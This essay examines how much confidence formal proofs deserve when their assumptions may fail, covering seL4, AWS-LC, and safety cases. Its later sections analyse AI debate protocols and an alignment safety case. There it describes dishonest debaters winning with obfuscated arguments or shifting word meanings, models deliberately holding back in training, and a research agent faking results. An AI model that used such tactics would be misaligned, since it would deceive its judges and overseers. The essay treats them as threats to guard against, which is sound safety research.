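Anyone deciding whether to rely on a verified system needs to know how likely it is to fail. A proof doesn't give that probability, because its conclusion depends on assumptions that may be false. Scientific estimates of rare catastrophes have the same limitation, and Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, correct for it with a basic rule of probability:

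*P(failure) = P(failure | sound) × P(sound) + P(failure | unsound) × P(unsound).*

The vertical bar means "given that". A proof about a system is "sound" if its logic and all its assumptions, including the specification, are right.

Suppose a report argues convincingly that the chance of a catastrophe is one in a billion. Suppose also that there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument contains a serious flaw, and that in that case the chance of the catastrophe is one in a thousand. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the risk, which makes the total about a thousand times the published figure.

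If a proof is sound, the probability of failure, P(failure | sound), is usually zero or something like 2⁻¹²⁸, an attacker's chance of guessing a key. Most of the remaining risk therefore comes from the possibility that the argument is unsound, unless that is just as unlikely, and few human arguments are that reliable. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that papers in leading journals do. Many flawed papers are never retracted.

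"Probing the Improbable" uses the safety of particle colliders as its main example. Physicists had calculated that RHIC, an American collider, had less than a two in a billion chance per year of destroying the Earth by creating a dangerous form of matter. The calculation took about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the calculated risk.

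RHIC had been running for five years when Nick Bostrom and Max Tegmark, who later co-wrote *Provably safe systems*, found a gap in the argument that it was safe. The argument had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but nobody could have observed any other outcome. Their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower, so the flaw had not concealed a danger. Flawed proofs in mathematics often have true conclusions too. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* collects many examples, though its evidence is mostly anecdotal. OCB2 was an exception, because its security proof was flawed and the claim it was meant to prove was false.

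### Ten assumptions at 99 per cent

Suppose a proof depends on ten independent assumptions, each 99 per cent likely to hold. All ten hold with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.904, so there is a 9.6 per cent chance that at least one is false. If a false assumption leads to failure one time in five, the risk is 0.096 × 0.2, or about 1.9 per cent. Small changes to the example show what this number depends on:

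| Change to the example | Chance that every assumption holds | Risk of failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4% | 1.9% |
| The theorem's own figure for failure falls from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻³⁰ | 90.4% | 1.9% |
| Each assumption is 99.9% likely to hold | 99.0% | 0.2% |
| There is a 20% chance that the list omits an important assumption | 72.4% | 5.5% |
| The ten assumptions all hold or all fail together | 99.0% | 0.2% |
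| An attacker can exploit any false assumption | 90.4% | 9.6% |

Neither a better figure inside the theorem nor a smaller ε in a proof about guaranteed safe AI makes a visible difference to overall confidence. Doubt about the list of assumptions matters much more. It is also the hardest doubt to quantify, because nobody can estimate the probability of an assumption they haven't thought of.

The risk is lower when assumptions fail together, because the proof needs all ten and failures that coincide affect fewer occasions. If all ten always failed at once, the risk would be only 1 per cent, even if losing them made failure certain. Shared failures increase the risk when a designer relies on one safeguard to work if another fails. Two independent safeguards that each fail 1 per cent of the time will both fail one time in 10,000. If the same fault always disables both, they will both fail one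 time in 100. A mistake in a hardware model could cause a verified kernel and a verified monitoring program running on that kernel to fail together.

### Inside and outside the argument

The writer Scott Alexander distinguishes confidence inside an argument, which is the probability the argument gives its conclusion, from confidence outside it, which also allows for the argument being wrong. If an election model gives a candidate a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning, someone with no other information should be much less sure than that, because programmers and political scientists make mistakes far more often than once in a billion times. For a theorem, inside confidence is 100 per cent, so all the doubt comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

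A reader who learns that an argument is flawed goes back to what they would have believed without it. An argument with a 1 per cent chance of being unsound can therefore reduce their estimate of a risk by a factor of 100 at most. In the example with ten assumptions, the limit is a factor of about ten. Someone who would have put the risk at 20 per cent without the proof should now put it at about 1.9 per cent.

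A second argument can justify more confidence if it rests on different assumptions. Ord and colleagues praise a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider for using several arguments. One was that any microscopic black holes would evaporate at once. Another was that, if they didn't, black holes created by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If a proof has a 9.6 per cent chance of being unsound and an independent argument has a 10 per cent chance, the chance that both are unsound is less than 1 per cent. A second proof that uses the same hardware model as the first adds much less assurance.

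### An attacker who looks for the false assumption

A one-in-five chance that a false assumption causes failure is reasonable when the conditions for failure arise by accident. An attacker looks for those conditions, so the chance may be close to 100 per cent, which raises the overall risk to 9.6 per cent. If 1,000 organisations run the system, each with its own 9.6 per cent chance of a false assumption, about 96 of them are exposed. An attacker can scan for them, just as researchers scanned the internet for vulnerable SSH servers.

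"99 per cent likely to hold" is also ambiguous. It can express a degree of belief about something fixed, such as whether a cipher is strong, or describe how often something happens, such as a memory chip keeping its contents. Attackers can change that frequency, as row-hammer attacks do with memory errors, so a defender learns little from an error rate measured in ordinary use.

*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) shows that even accurate probabilities can lead a defender to the wrong decision. In its example, attack A has a 30 per cent chance of success and attack B a 60 per cent chance, and either would kill a million people. The defender can reduce the deaths from one attack to 100,000, or from both to 200,000. B looks like the attacker's better choice, so a defender who follows a conventional analysis spends all the money on stopping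 B.

But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work. There is a 40 per cent chance it won't, in which case the attacker tries A. Defending only against B then saves 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives on average. Defending against both saves 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000. The probability of each attack depends on what the attacker knows, which the defender may not be able to find out.

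The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) adds that these probabilities change as defenders protect their targets. Brown and Cox recommend choosing the defence that does best under the worst plausible probabilities. Someone reading a security proof can similarly suppose each assumption false in turn and ask how much damage an attacker could then do.

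### The probability of perfection

Regulators expect an airliner's systems to fail catastrophically no more than about once in a billion flight-hours. Engineers can measure failure rates down to about one in 10,000 by testing, but Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, cites a calculation that testing for the aircraft requirement could take 114,000 years. A proof can cover cases that nobody has time to test, but it doesn't produce a failure rate.

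Bev Littlewood, a specialist in software reliability, proposed asking how likely the software is to be perfect, meaning that it will never have a critical failure however long it runs. Unlike correctness, perfection requires the specification to be right too. If one assumes pessimistically that imperfect software always fails, the rule from *Probing the Improbable* reduces to

*P(failure) ≤ P(imperfect).*

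This is most useful for a simple backup to a complicated system. The Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain has two systems that can shut down its reactor, one with about 100,000 lines of software and a much simpler one that is hard-wired. Engineers can't just multiply the failure rates of two complex systems, because a situation that defeats one is often difficult for the other too. Perfection, however, doesn't vary from one situation to the next. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, therefore derive this limit on the chance that both fail when needed:

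*P(failure) ≤ C + pA × pB.*

Here pA is the main system's probability of failure, pB is the probability that the backup is imperfect, and C covers faults that could affect both, such as a misunderstood requirement. Their illustrative values of C = 10⁻⁵, pA = 10⁻³ and pB = 10⁻² give a total of 2 × 10⁻⁵. If a better proof reduced pB to 10⁻⁴, the total would fall only to about 1.01 × 10⁻⁵, because the shared faults would remain. British guidance for civil nuclear systems recommends never claiming a value below 10⁻⁵ for shared faults.

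An assessor still has to choose pB. Drawing on experience, Rushby ranks the ways a verified program could be imperfect, with mistakes in the formal specification first, gaps in what the proof covers second, and faults in the proof tool a distant third. He considers a probability of about 10⁻⁴ achievable for each of the first two and 10⁻⁵ for the third. The bugs in verified distributed systems suggest a different order, since most were in unverified interface code. Rushby leaves out mistaken requirements because they would undermine the case for the whole system and not just its software. He thinks they are the main source of failure in safety-critical systems, so a small pB may exclude the largest risk.

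The main objection is that little data supports these probabilities. Littlewood and Rushby acknowledge that there is "no experience in assessing probabilities of imperfection", and Murray and van Oorschot call quantification without plenty of data "necessarily fraught". Measuring a pB of 10⁻⁴ directly would require following tens of thousands of comparable verified programs and counting those that ever failed. A later paper, *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system*, uses the operating record of earlier, similar systems. That is a reasonable answer for reactor protection, but the first system of a new kind has no such record.

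The method is more convincing as a way to find the largest doubt than as a source of final figures. Littlewood and a colleague, Andrey Povyakalo, later found a rule that gives the remaining doubt alongside the failure probability. If an assessor is 95 per cent confident that pA is below 10⁻⁴ and 90 per cent confident that pB is below 10⁻⁴, they can be 85 per cent confident that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸, though the remaining 15 per cent doubt deserves more attention than the 10⁻⁸.

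### What a proof with doubtful assumptions is worth

A proof with a 9.6 per cent chance of being unsound is still worth considering, because other kinds of evidence also rest on assumptions, often ones that are less likely to hold. Murray and van Oorschot compare proof with fuzzing, where a clean result rules out memory errors only if the program never enters a state that the fuzzer missed. They judge the chance of this condition holding to be vanishingly small for any substantial program. The assumptions behind a proof may well be true, so a proof can be the strongest evidence available for ruling out a whole class of programming errors, even when the hardware is in doubt.

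Testers can also use a proof to decide where to look for flaws. Rushby recommends testing verified software thoroughly because tests probe the proof's assumptions, which professional penetration testers already consider the most attractive points to attack. If such testing justified raising confidence in each of the example's ten assumptions from 99 to 99.9 per cent, the risk would fall from 1.9 to 0.2 per cent.

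Even an unfinished proof can be useful, because working on it forces people to examine a design closely. Long after the publication of the Needham-Schroeder protocol, a method for two parties to authenticate each other, Gavin Lowe used formal methods to find an attack on it. Finding and fixing that flaw would have been useful even if no one had completed a proof of security.

When an assumption behind a proof fails, however, the system may lose all its protection or hardly any, and it is often unclear from the proof which. For example, seL4's confidentiality theorem assumes that device interrupts are off. An operator who turns them on might reasonably expect the kernel to still keep programs' memory separate. Murray and van Oorschot think a narrower theorem guaranteeing this may be "hiding inside" the existing one, but nobody had proved it when they wrote.

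### When a proof should change a reader's mind

The effect of a proof also depends on how much of the risk it addresses. Suppose a system has a 20 per cent chance of serious failure, of which programming errors account for 18 percentage points. A proof that rules out those errors, but has a 9.6 per cent chance of being unsound, reduces the chance of serious failure to 2 + 18 × 0.096, or about 3.7 per cent. If programming errors account for only 2 of the 20 points, the same proof reduces it only to 18.2 per cent. An attacker who is blocked on one route may also try another, which would make the benefit smaller.

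Littlewood and Rushby point out that some methods completely eliminate certain kinds of fault, but that engineers generally can't tell how much this improves a particular system. A reader therefore has to roughly judge which faults were the main danger before the proof existed.

A proof should raise a reader's confidence a lot if it rules out the faults they were most worried about and if capable people have tried to break its assumptions. Someone who feared that a bug in seL4's C code would let one program overwrite another's memory now has good reason to worry much less, at least on a verified configuration. A proof should make little difference if the reader's doubts concern the specification or something outside the model. For example, a proof that a DNA synthesiser refuses every sequence on its list should barely reassure someone who fears that customers will order dangerous sequences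 that biologists haven't yet identified.

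## How to state the scope and assumptions of a guarantee

Readers can't tell whether a proof addresses the faults they are worried about unless its developers state clearly what it covers. Governments, companies and researchers have tried several ways of stating this. All of them help, but each has failed in ways that matter to anyone writing about a proof about AI.

### Common Criteria certificates

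Developers who want a Common Criteria certificate must first define a target of evaluation, which is the exact part, version and configuration of the product that a laboratory will examine. They also write a security target, which lists the threats the product should resist, the assumptions about how and where people will use it, and the security functions it provides. The laboratory evaluates the product against the security target at one of seven assurance levels, where a higher level means a more thorough examination rather than stronger protection.

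Windows 2000 received a level 4 certificate in 2002. The evaluation used a standard list of requirements meant for "an assumed non-hostile and well-managed user community", whose members might breach security casually or by accident. The certificate was accurate, but it gave little assurance about a server on the open internet. Buyers who compared products by level alone would have missed this condition, because it was in the supporting documents.

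An evaluation can also be wrong even when its scope is well defined. In 2017 researchers discovered that a library from the chipmaker Infineon generated RSA keys that attackers could factor. The affected devices included chips with level 5 certificates.

### Lists of assumptions at seL4 and Amazon

seL4's developers wrote their public list of assumptions for people with a technical background but no training in formal verification. They keep two assumptions apart from the main list, namely that the logic behind the proofs is consistent and that the proof software checked this proof correctly. seL4 advises anyone who is worried about the proof to worry about the main list instead.

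People still call the kernel "unhackable" despite the list, and the list didn't reveal the covert channel that Lyons found in 2012. It also describes the proofs only in general, so users must check a second list to find out what applies to their own processor. The second list includes a warning that users may expect behaviour that no proof yet covers.

Amazon states at the start of its documentation for AWS-LC, its cryptographic library, that the proofs cover "portions" of the library. A table then lists the verified functions, processors and compiler for each algorithm, along with named caveats. In one version, the entry for AES-GCM, a common encryption method, had seven caveats. Among other limits, the proof covered only messages of whole 16-byte blocks, and it did not cover additional data, which AES-GCM can authenticate without encrypting. TLS authenticates such data with every message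 it encrypts using AES-GCM, so the proof left out one of the method's main uses.

The table is more precise than most summaries of a proof, but the precision makes it hard to use. The entry for ECDSA, a signature scheme, had 13 caveats, and that version of the page didn't define two of them. A reader also can't tell how serious a caveat is from a name like "ToolGap", which means that engineers verified adjacent pieces of code with different tools and assumed that the results fit together.

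AWS (2024) also stated a scope in one sentence, claiming in a conference talk that running two elliptic-curve functions, "with their specific sequence of object code bytes", on an Arm64 or x86-64 processor gives the result that the mathematical specification requires. The same slide listed three main assumptions: that the processor model matches reality, that the specification is correct, and that the proof checker works. The claim identifies the code, the property and the hardware, and it does not cover the rest of the library.

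Developers can also mark in the code which parts are verified. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, a 2026 paper about Microsoft's SymCrypt library, describes labelling verified code with the attribute "verify" so programmers can see what a change might affect.

### Kobeissi's recommended practices

Documentation can be detailed and still wrong, as libcrux's status page was when it listed a module as verified although the build skipped its proof. Kobeissi proposed several practices to prevent this. According to Red Sky Alliance's *When Computer-Proven Security Leaves Room for Doubt*, he recommends that developers:

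- publish a machine-readable list of the modules, properties and platforms that have completed proofs;
- run every proof after every change, and flag slow proofs instead of skipping them;
- make proof tools report an error, not a success, when someone has switched full checking off;
- state limitations as prominently as capabilities.

He also describes a review that an outsider can do with a text editor and ordinary command-line tools. The reviewer searches the code and build files for anything exempt from proof, then compares the specification with the published standard, confirms that the build sends the proofs to a checker, and finally compares the public claims with what the build does. This would have exposed the false entry on libcrux's status page.

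A scope statement has to include the build settings as well as the modules and platforms, because the same source code can behave differently in different builds. In one of Kobeissi's demonstrations for Symbolic Software, the proof assumes that a program stops if a number grows too large for its type. That is true of Rust's debug builds, which programmers use for testing, but in the release builds that users normally run, the number silently wraps around.

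### Safety cases

Engineers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power write a safety case to explain whether a system is safe to use, which a proof's scope statement does not do. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) defines a safety case as an organised argument, backed by evidence, for believing a system safe in the particular setting where people will use it. A proof can be one piece of that evidence among many. The writer of a safety case divides the main claim into smaller claims until evidence can support each one, and lists possible facts that would defeat the argument.

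A safety case can fail if its writers already believe the conclusion. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people preparing the safety case had treated the task as paperwork and had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years.

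Several AI companies have committed to producing safety cases or similar documents. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises research on alignment safety cases for diverging from established practice. These cases mostly justify a system after developers have built it, whereas engineers in other fields use a safety case to manage hazards throughout a system's life. A case written once, before release, can become false when the model or its users change.

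### A scope statement for alignment results

Researchers who prove something relevant to alignment could combine the best of these practices in a statement with seven fields:

1. **The exact object.** Give the version of the theorem and, if the proof concerns software or a trained model, the version and build settings of that too.
2. **The property.** State it in formal notation and in plain words, so that a specialist can check whether the two agree.
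3. **Attackers and operating conditions.** State what an adversary can see, do and compute, and where and how the system must run.
4. **Assumptions.** For each one, state whether it concerns the operator's setup, the attacker or the world, and whether somebody has tested it, is monitoring it, or has no support for it.
5. **Trusted tools.** Include translators, compilers, checkers and unproved libraries. For hax, Kobeissi counts 35 translation steps and 113 operations that its proof library describes by axiom.
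6. **Exclusions.** List whatever a reader might reasonably expect the proof to cover but which it doesn't.
7. **Changes that void the result.** Bhargavan calls proofs "living artifacts" because verified code can lose its guarantee when someone modifies it. Further training can do the same to a model.

"Tested" should mean that someone has tried to show the assumption false and has published how. "Monitored" should mean that operators would notice a failure in time to act. If developers know an assumption is false, they should list it as an exclusion. For example, seL4's developers assume that the hardware model includes every information channel, but they could instead state that the proof excludes timing channels.

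Recording why an assumption remains unproved also helps. In the proofs about SP1 that the Ethereum Foundation describes, according to a comment beside one axiom, the programmers could not prove it directly because the proof software did not unfold a loop. A reviewer can see from this that the obstacle was technical and that it may be worth trying to prove the axiom again.

### The theorems about debate

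Debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. One AI defends an answer, another looks for flaws, and a human judge, or a model that imitates one, decides who wins. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in 2018 and proved that a judge with limited time could use it to settle very complex questions, assuming the debaters had unlimited computing power.

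Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras removed this assumption in "Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate" (2023). Suppose an argument with a million steps would settle a question, and a person could check any single step. In the simplest form of their idea, one debater writes out the whole argument, the other points to a wrong step, and the judge checks only that step. They proved that an honest debater can win with roughly the work needed to go through the argument, even against a dishonest opponent with vastly more computing power.

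The drawback is that someone must write out the full argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) notes that for a large computer program, this would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works. It takes less work to let the debaters divide a claim into parts, choose one part to examine, divide that again, and continue until a person can judge what remains.

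This less demanding method, recursive debate, allows a kind of cheating called an obfuscated argument. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that x is prime when it is the product of two huge primes. The debater divides the numbers from 2 to √x into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor of x. A quick test shows that x isn't prime, so both debaters know that one of the ten claims is false. But neither can find out which without factoring x, so the honest debater can't point to the mistake.

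The 2025 paper changes the rules to make this strategy unprofitable:

1. A prover divides the question into q subclaims.
2. An estimator gives the probability that each subclaim is true.
3. The prover chooses a subclaim and states whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. The two repeat the process on that subclaim for a fixed number of rounds, and human judgement settles the last one.

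In each round, the prover gains points from the estimator by correctly predicting the direction of an error. In the example, the estimator no longer has to find the false claim and can instead give each of the ten claims a 90 per cent chance of being true. Whichever claim the prover chooses is probably true, so the estimate is probably wrong by only 0.1 and the prover gains little.

An honest prover can still lose if its conclusion depends too delicately on the subclaims. The theorem therefore requires arguments to be stable, with a parameter ρ:

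*If each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε.*

Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug found that it works, and the claim is that most did. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn this claim, so ρ = 4. If an argument needs all ten of its steps to be right, ρ = 10, because a 1 per cent chance of error in each step can add up to a 10 per cent chance of error in the whole argument.

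The paper's result about training concerns equilibrium, where neither AI could gain much by changing its strategy, given that the estimator responds to the prover's strategy. If the arguments have d levels of subclaims, then under the conditions below, in every near-equilibrium,

*P(the prover's answer is correct) > 1 − 5ε.*

The theorem assumes that the prover can answer the question and every subclaim correctly for all but a fraction ε/ρᵈ⁺¹ of questions, and that the arguments are stable for all but the same fraction. It also assumes that the AIs are within ε/ρᵈ⁺¹ points of equilibrium, in a game whose last round is worth up to one point. With ε = 0.01, ρ = 4 and d = 5, the fraction is 0.01/4096, or about 2.4 in a million, so the first two conditions must hold for nearly every question. If all three hold, the theorem guarantees that more than 95 per cent of answers are correct.

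Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proved that a suitable estimator exists and needs only moderately more computation than the prover when q is small. The computation required grows in proportion to 2³ᵠ, which is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. They construct the estimator with a procedure that nobody could run, because each step requires knowing the true answers. The theorem therefore doesn't show that training will find this estimator.

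The version of the paper also matters. An earlier preprint had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability with the wrong kind of probability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the error, and the July 2026 revision contains the new definition. Someone who cites only "the 2025 debate theorem" could be citing the faulty version.

### From the debate theorem to a trained model

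The first table fills in six of the seven fields for the equilibrium theorem:

| Field | Entry for the theorem |
|---|---|
| Object | The mathematical game and its equilibrium theorem, July 2026 revision |
| Property | Above 1 − 5ε of the prover's answers are correct, averaged over a fixed distribution of questions |
| Attackers and conditions | A prover limited to a fixed set of strategies, facing an estimator with moderately more computation |
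| Trusted tools | The written proof, the source of random numbers, the human judgements and the software that runs the debate |
| Exclusions | Any particular question; questions unlike those in training; harm from correct answers |
| Changes that void it | New debate rules or rewards, different judges, further training by another method, or a new kind of question |

Most of the difficulty is in the remaining field, the assumptions. Buhl and colleagues wrote their sketch in May 2025, before the new protocol was public, to work out what a developer would have to show about a real system. They imagine an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. It works in an offline datacentre for about 12 hours and produces a report. Staff then reset the datacentre, which erases everything but the report. The developer wants to show that the agent can't sabotage the research, for example by faking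 results.

Their argument has four main claims: that training has brought the agent close to equilibrium, that agents at equilibrium are mostly honest, that the agent stays honest during use, and that its few remaining errors can't cause unacceptable harm. "Honest" here means giving correct answers. The second table shows what these claims depend on, sorted by Murray and van Oorschot's three kinds of assumption:

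| Assumption | Kind | Support in the sketch |
|---|---|---|
| Training finds a near-equilibrium of the whole game | Hypothesis about the domain | Weak evidence from simpler games |
| The models don't deliberately hold back in training | Expectation about attackers | Unsupported |
| The arguments are stable | Hypothesis about the domain | Unsupported |
| Human judges, and models that imitate them, make few systematic errors | Hypothesis about the domain | Testable in mathematics, less so elsewhere |
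| Retraining continues often enough to keep errors rare | Environmental | Operators could monitor it |
| The datacentre stays offline, and resets work | Environmental | Operators could test and monitor it |
| Serious harm takes more wrong actions than the error rate allows | Hypothesis about the domain | Needs an analysis of possible attacks |

A model holds back if it avoids trying a strategy because training would reinforce that strategy. For example, a debater might never use certain good counterarguments, to keep people from learning about them. The theorem can't rule this out, because it describes equilibrium and a model that holds back might never reach it. Buhl and colleagues call this a major gap and offer research ideas for closing it. They say their reason for treating it as the main obstacle to reaching equilibrium is "mostly a hunch".

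Developers can use the prover's score as a partial check on training, because Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that at equilibrium it falls below a known threshold if the prover can't produce suitable arguments. But a poorly trained estimator could also let a dishonest prover score well, so developers would need separate evidence that the estimator plays well.

Even a 95 per cent success rate might not be enough. An agent that takes 1,000 actions during one task would get about 50 wrong, and if 20 well-chosen wrong actions could ruin the research, the developer can't claim that the agent is safe. Buhl and colleagues conservatively assume that every error does as much damage as possible, so they limit their argument to settings where a few errors can't cause a disaster. The argument doesn't cover an AI that makes a single decision of great importance.

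The prover might also give a word one meaning in one subclaim and another elsewhere. The judge sees only the last subclaim, so might not notice. The new protocol doesn't prevent this, although some older ones do. Buhl and colleagues conclude that the whole argument "is not strong with current techniques", which is a fair reading of the table.

### An overclaim and its correction

Someone might summarise this work in one sentence:

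*Debate training provably makes AI systems honest, even when they are more capable than their judges.*

This sentence turns a theorem about equilibrium into a claim about trained systems, and leaves out every condition. A better version is:

*If training brings two debating AIs close enough to equilibrium, and nearly every question has a stable argument whose parts the prover can answer, then the prover will answer most questions of that kind correctly; whether real training meets these conditions is unknown.*

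The correction is much longer, but a title could be as short as "At equilibrium, debate rewards correct answers to questions with stable arguments".

In their abstract, Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention the stability condition and claim only that an honest debater can win. They are looser in their discussion, where they write that, intuitively, their results demonstrate that one can design debates so that training "leads to correct behavior of the final trained models in most cases". The word "intuitively" is an important qualification that would be easy to leave out when quoting the sentence.

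### Readers who skip the caveats

Most people may skip a scope statement, so the main condition should go in the title or first sentence. A subtitle is less reliable because people drop it, as they could with Cohn's "The First Level". The main condition should be the one most likely to change a reader's decision, which for debate is the requirement that training reach equilibrium.

A study of health news gives researchers some reason to think that their own summaries affect what others repeat. In the study, published in the *BMJ* in 2014, Petroc Sumner and colleagues compared 462 press releases from British universities with the resulting news stories. When a press release exaggerated its advice to readers, 58 per cent of the stories did too, compared with 17 per cent when it didn't. The study was observational, and readers of security proofs may behave differently.

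Murray and van Oorschot's count of web pages calling seL4 "unhackable" shows how people describe the proofs, but not what buyers believe after reading a particular summary. Researchers could test this by giving buyers different summaries of the same theorem and asking which attacks the theorem rules out. One style worth testing is to state the limit in the same sentence as the claim. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*, a 2026 paper on AI-written proofs, does this when it says that verification covers the portable version of the code but not the versions that use special processor instructions.

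### Assumptions that nobody has listed

Nobody can list an assumption they haven't thought of, so a list of assumptions that looks complete could make readers overconfident. Developers can reduce this risk by testing the boundary of the proof. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit, PK, that detected 13 of the 16 bugs they found in distributed systems. Its tests didn't require anyone to write down in advance that, for example, a network might deliver half a request.

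The 81 per cent figure somewhat overstates how well such tests would do on a new system, because the researchers built the toolkit after finding the bugs. It does show that automated tests can catch this kind of mistake. Testers can use the same approach elsewhere by feeding unusual inputs to the unverified code, introducing a bug into the verified code to see whether the proof fails, and confirming that the proof checker rejects a false claim.

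Researchers could test debate in a similar way to the WPA2 model, which had to reproduce the KRACK attack before its proof of the patched protocol meant much. They could first train models under the older recursive rules on questions that lend themselves to obfuscated arguments, such as whether a large number is prime. If the dishonest debater learns to win, they could repeat the experiment under the new rules and see whether it stops winning.

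Buhl and colleagues also suggest a test in which developers keep the prover fixed and train the estimator further against it. Developers could also train models that deliberately hold back and check whether their methods detect this. The results belong in the scope statement even when the tests find nothing, because readers need to know how thorough the search was. A long, unsuccessful search by people who wanted to break the result supports it much more than a short one by its authors.

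### The cost of being candid

Researchers who state their scope honestly may lose funding or customers to competitors who don't. Kobeissi wrote for Symbolic Software that an honest description of Cryspen's work would mention only "portions" of the code and "certain properties", and would say that security also depends on the compiler, the processor and the operating system. He continued, "But that does not sell. It does not win grants." Kobeissi sells audits and offers no data, but a vendor has an obvious reason to prefer the shorter claim.

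Amazon publishes the caveats to its proofs about AWS-LC, and the library still has a US government certificate for cryptographic modules, so candour doesn't have to be ruinous. But Amazon doesn't depend on selling the proofs, and a start-up or a research group applying for a grant has more to lose. Appeals to honesty will therefore probably achieve less than requests from reviewers and buyers. If reviewers and buyers require the same seven fields from everyone, candid applicants will no longer look weaker than those who would otherwise leave the caveats out.

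Certification could help if laboratories knew how to evaluate a proof. Chapman, Petcher and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification of Cryptographic Software at AWS*, propose that developers submit their code, tests, proofs and tools together, so that a laboratory can rerun everything. They leave open how developers will present their assumptions, how others will challenge those assumptions, and what incentive laboratories have to accept such evidence. They suggest a trial evaluation of one or more verified algorithms to answer these questions.

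A company choosing a verified library can already ask which version and build the proof covers, and have an engineer spend a day on Kobeissi's review. A conference can ask authors for the seven fields at submission and have referees compare them with the abstract. Funders of alignment research can ask for a draft of the fields with the proposal and an updated version when the work is finished, so they can easily spot any assumption added to complete the proof.
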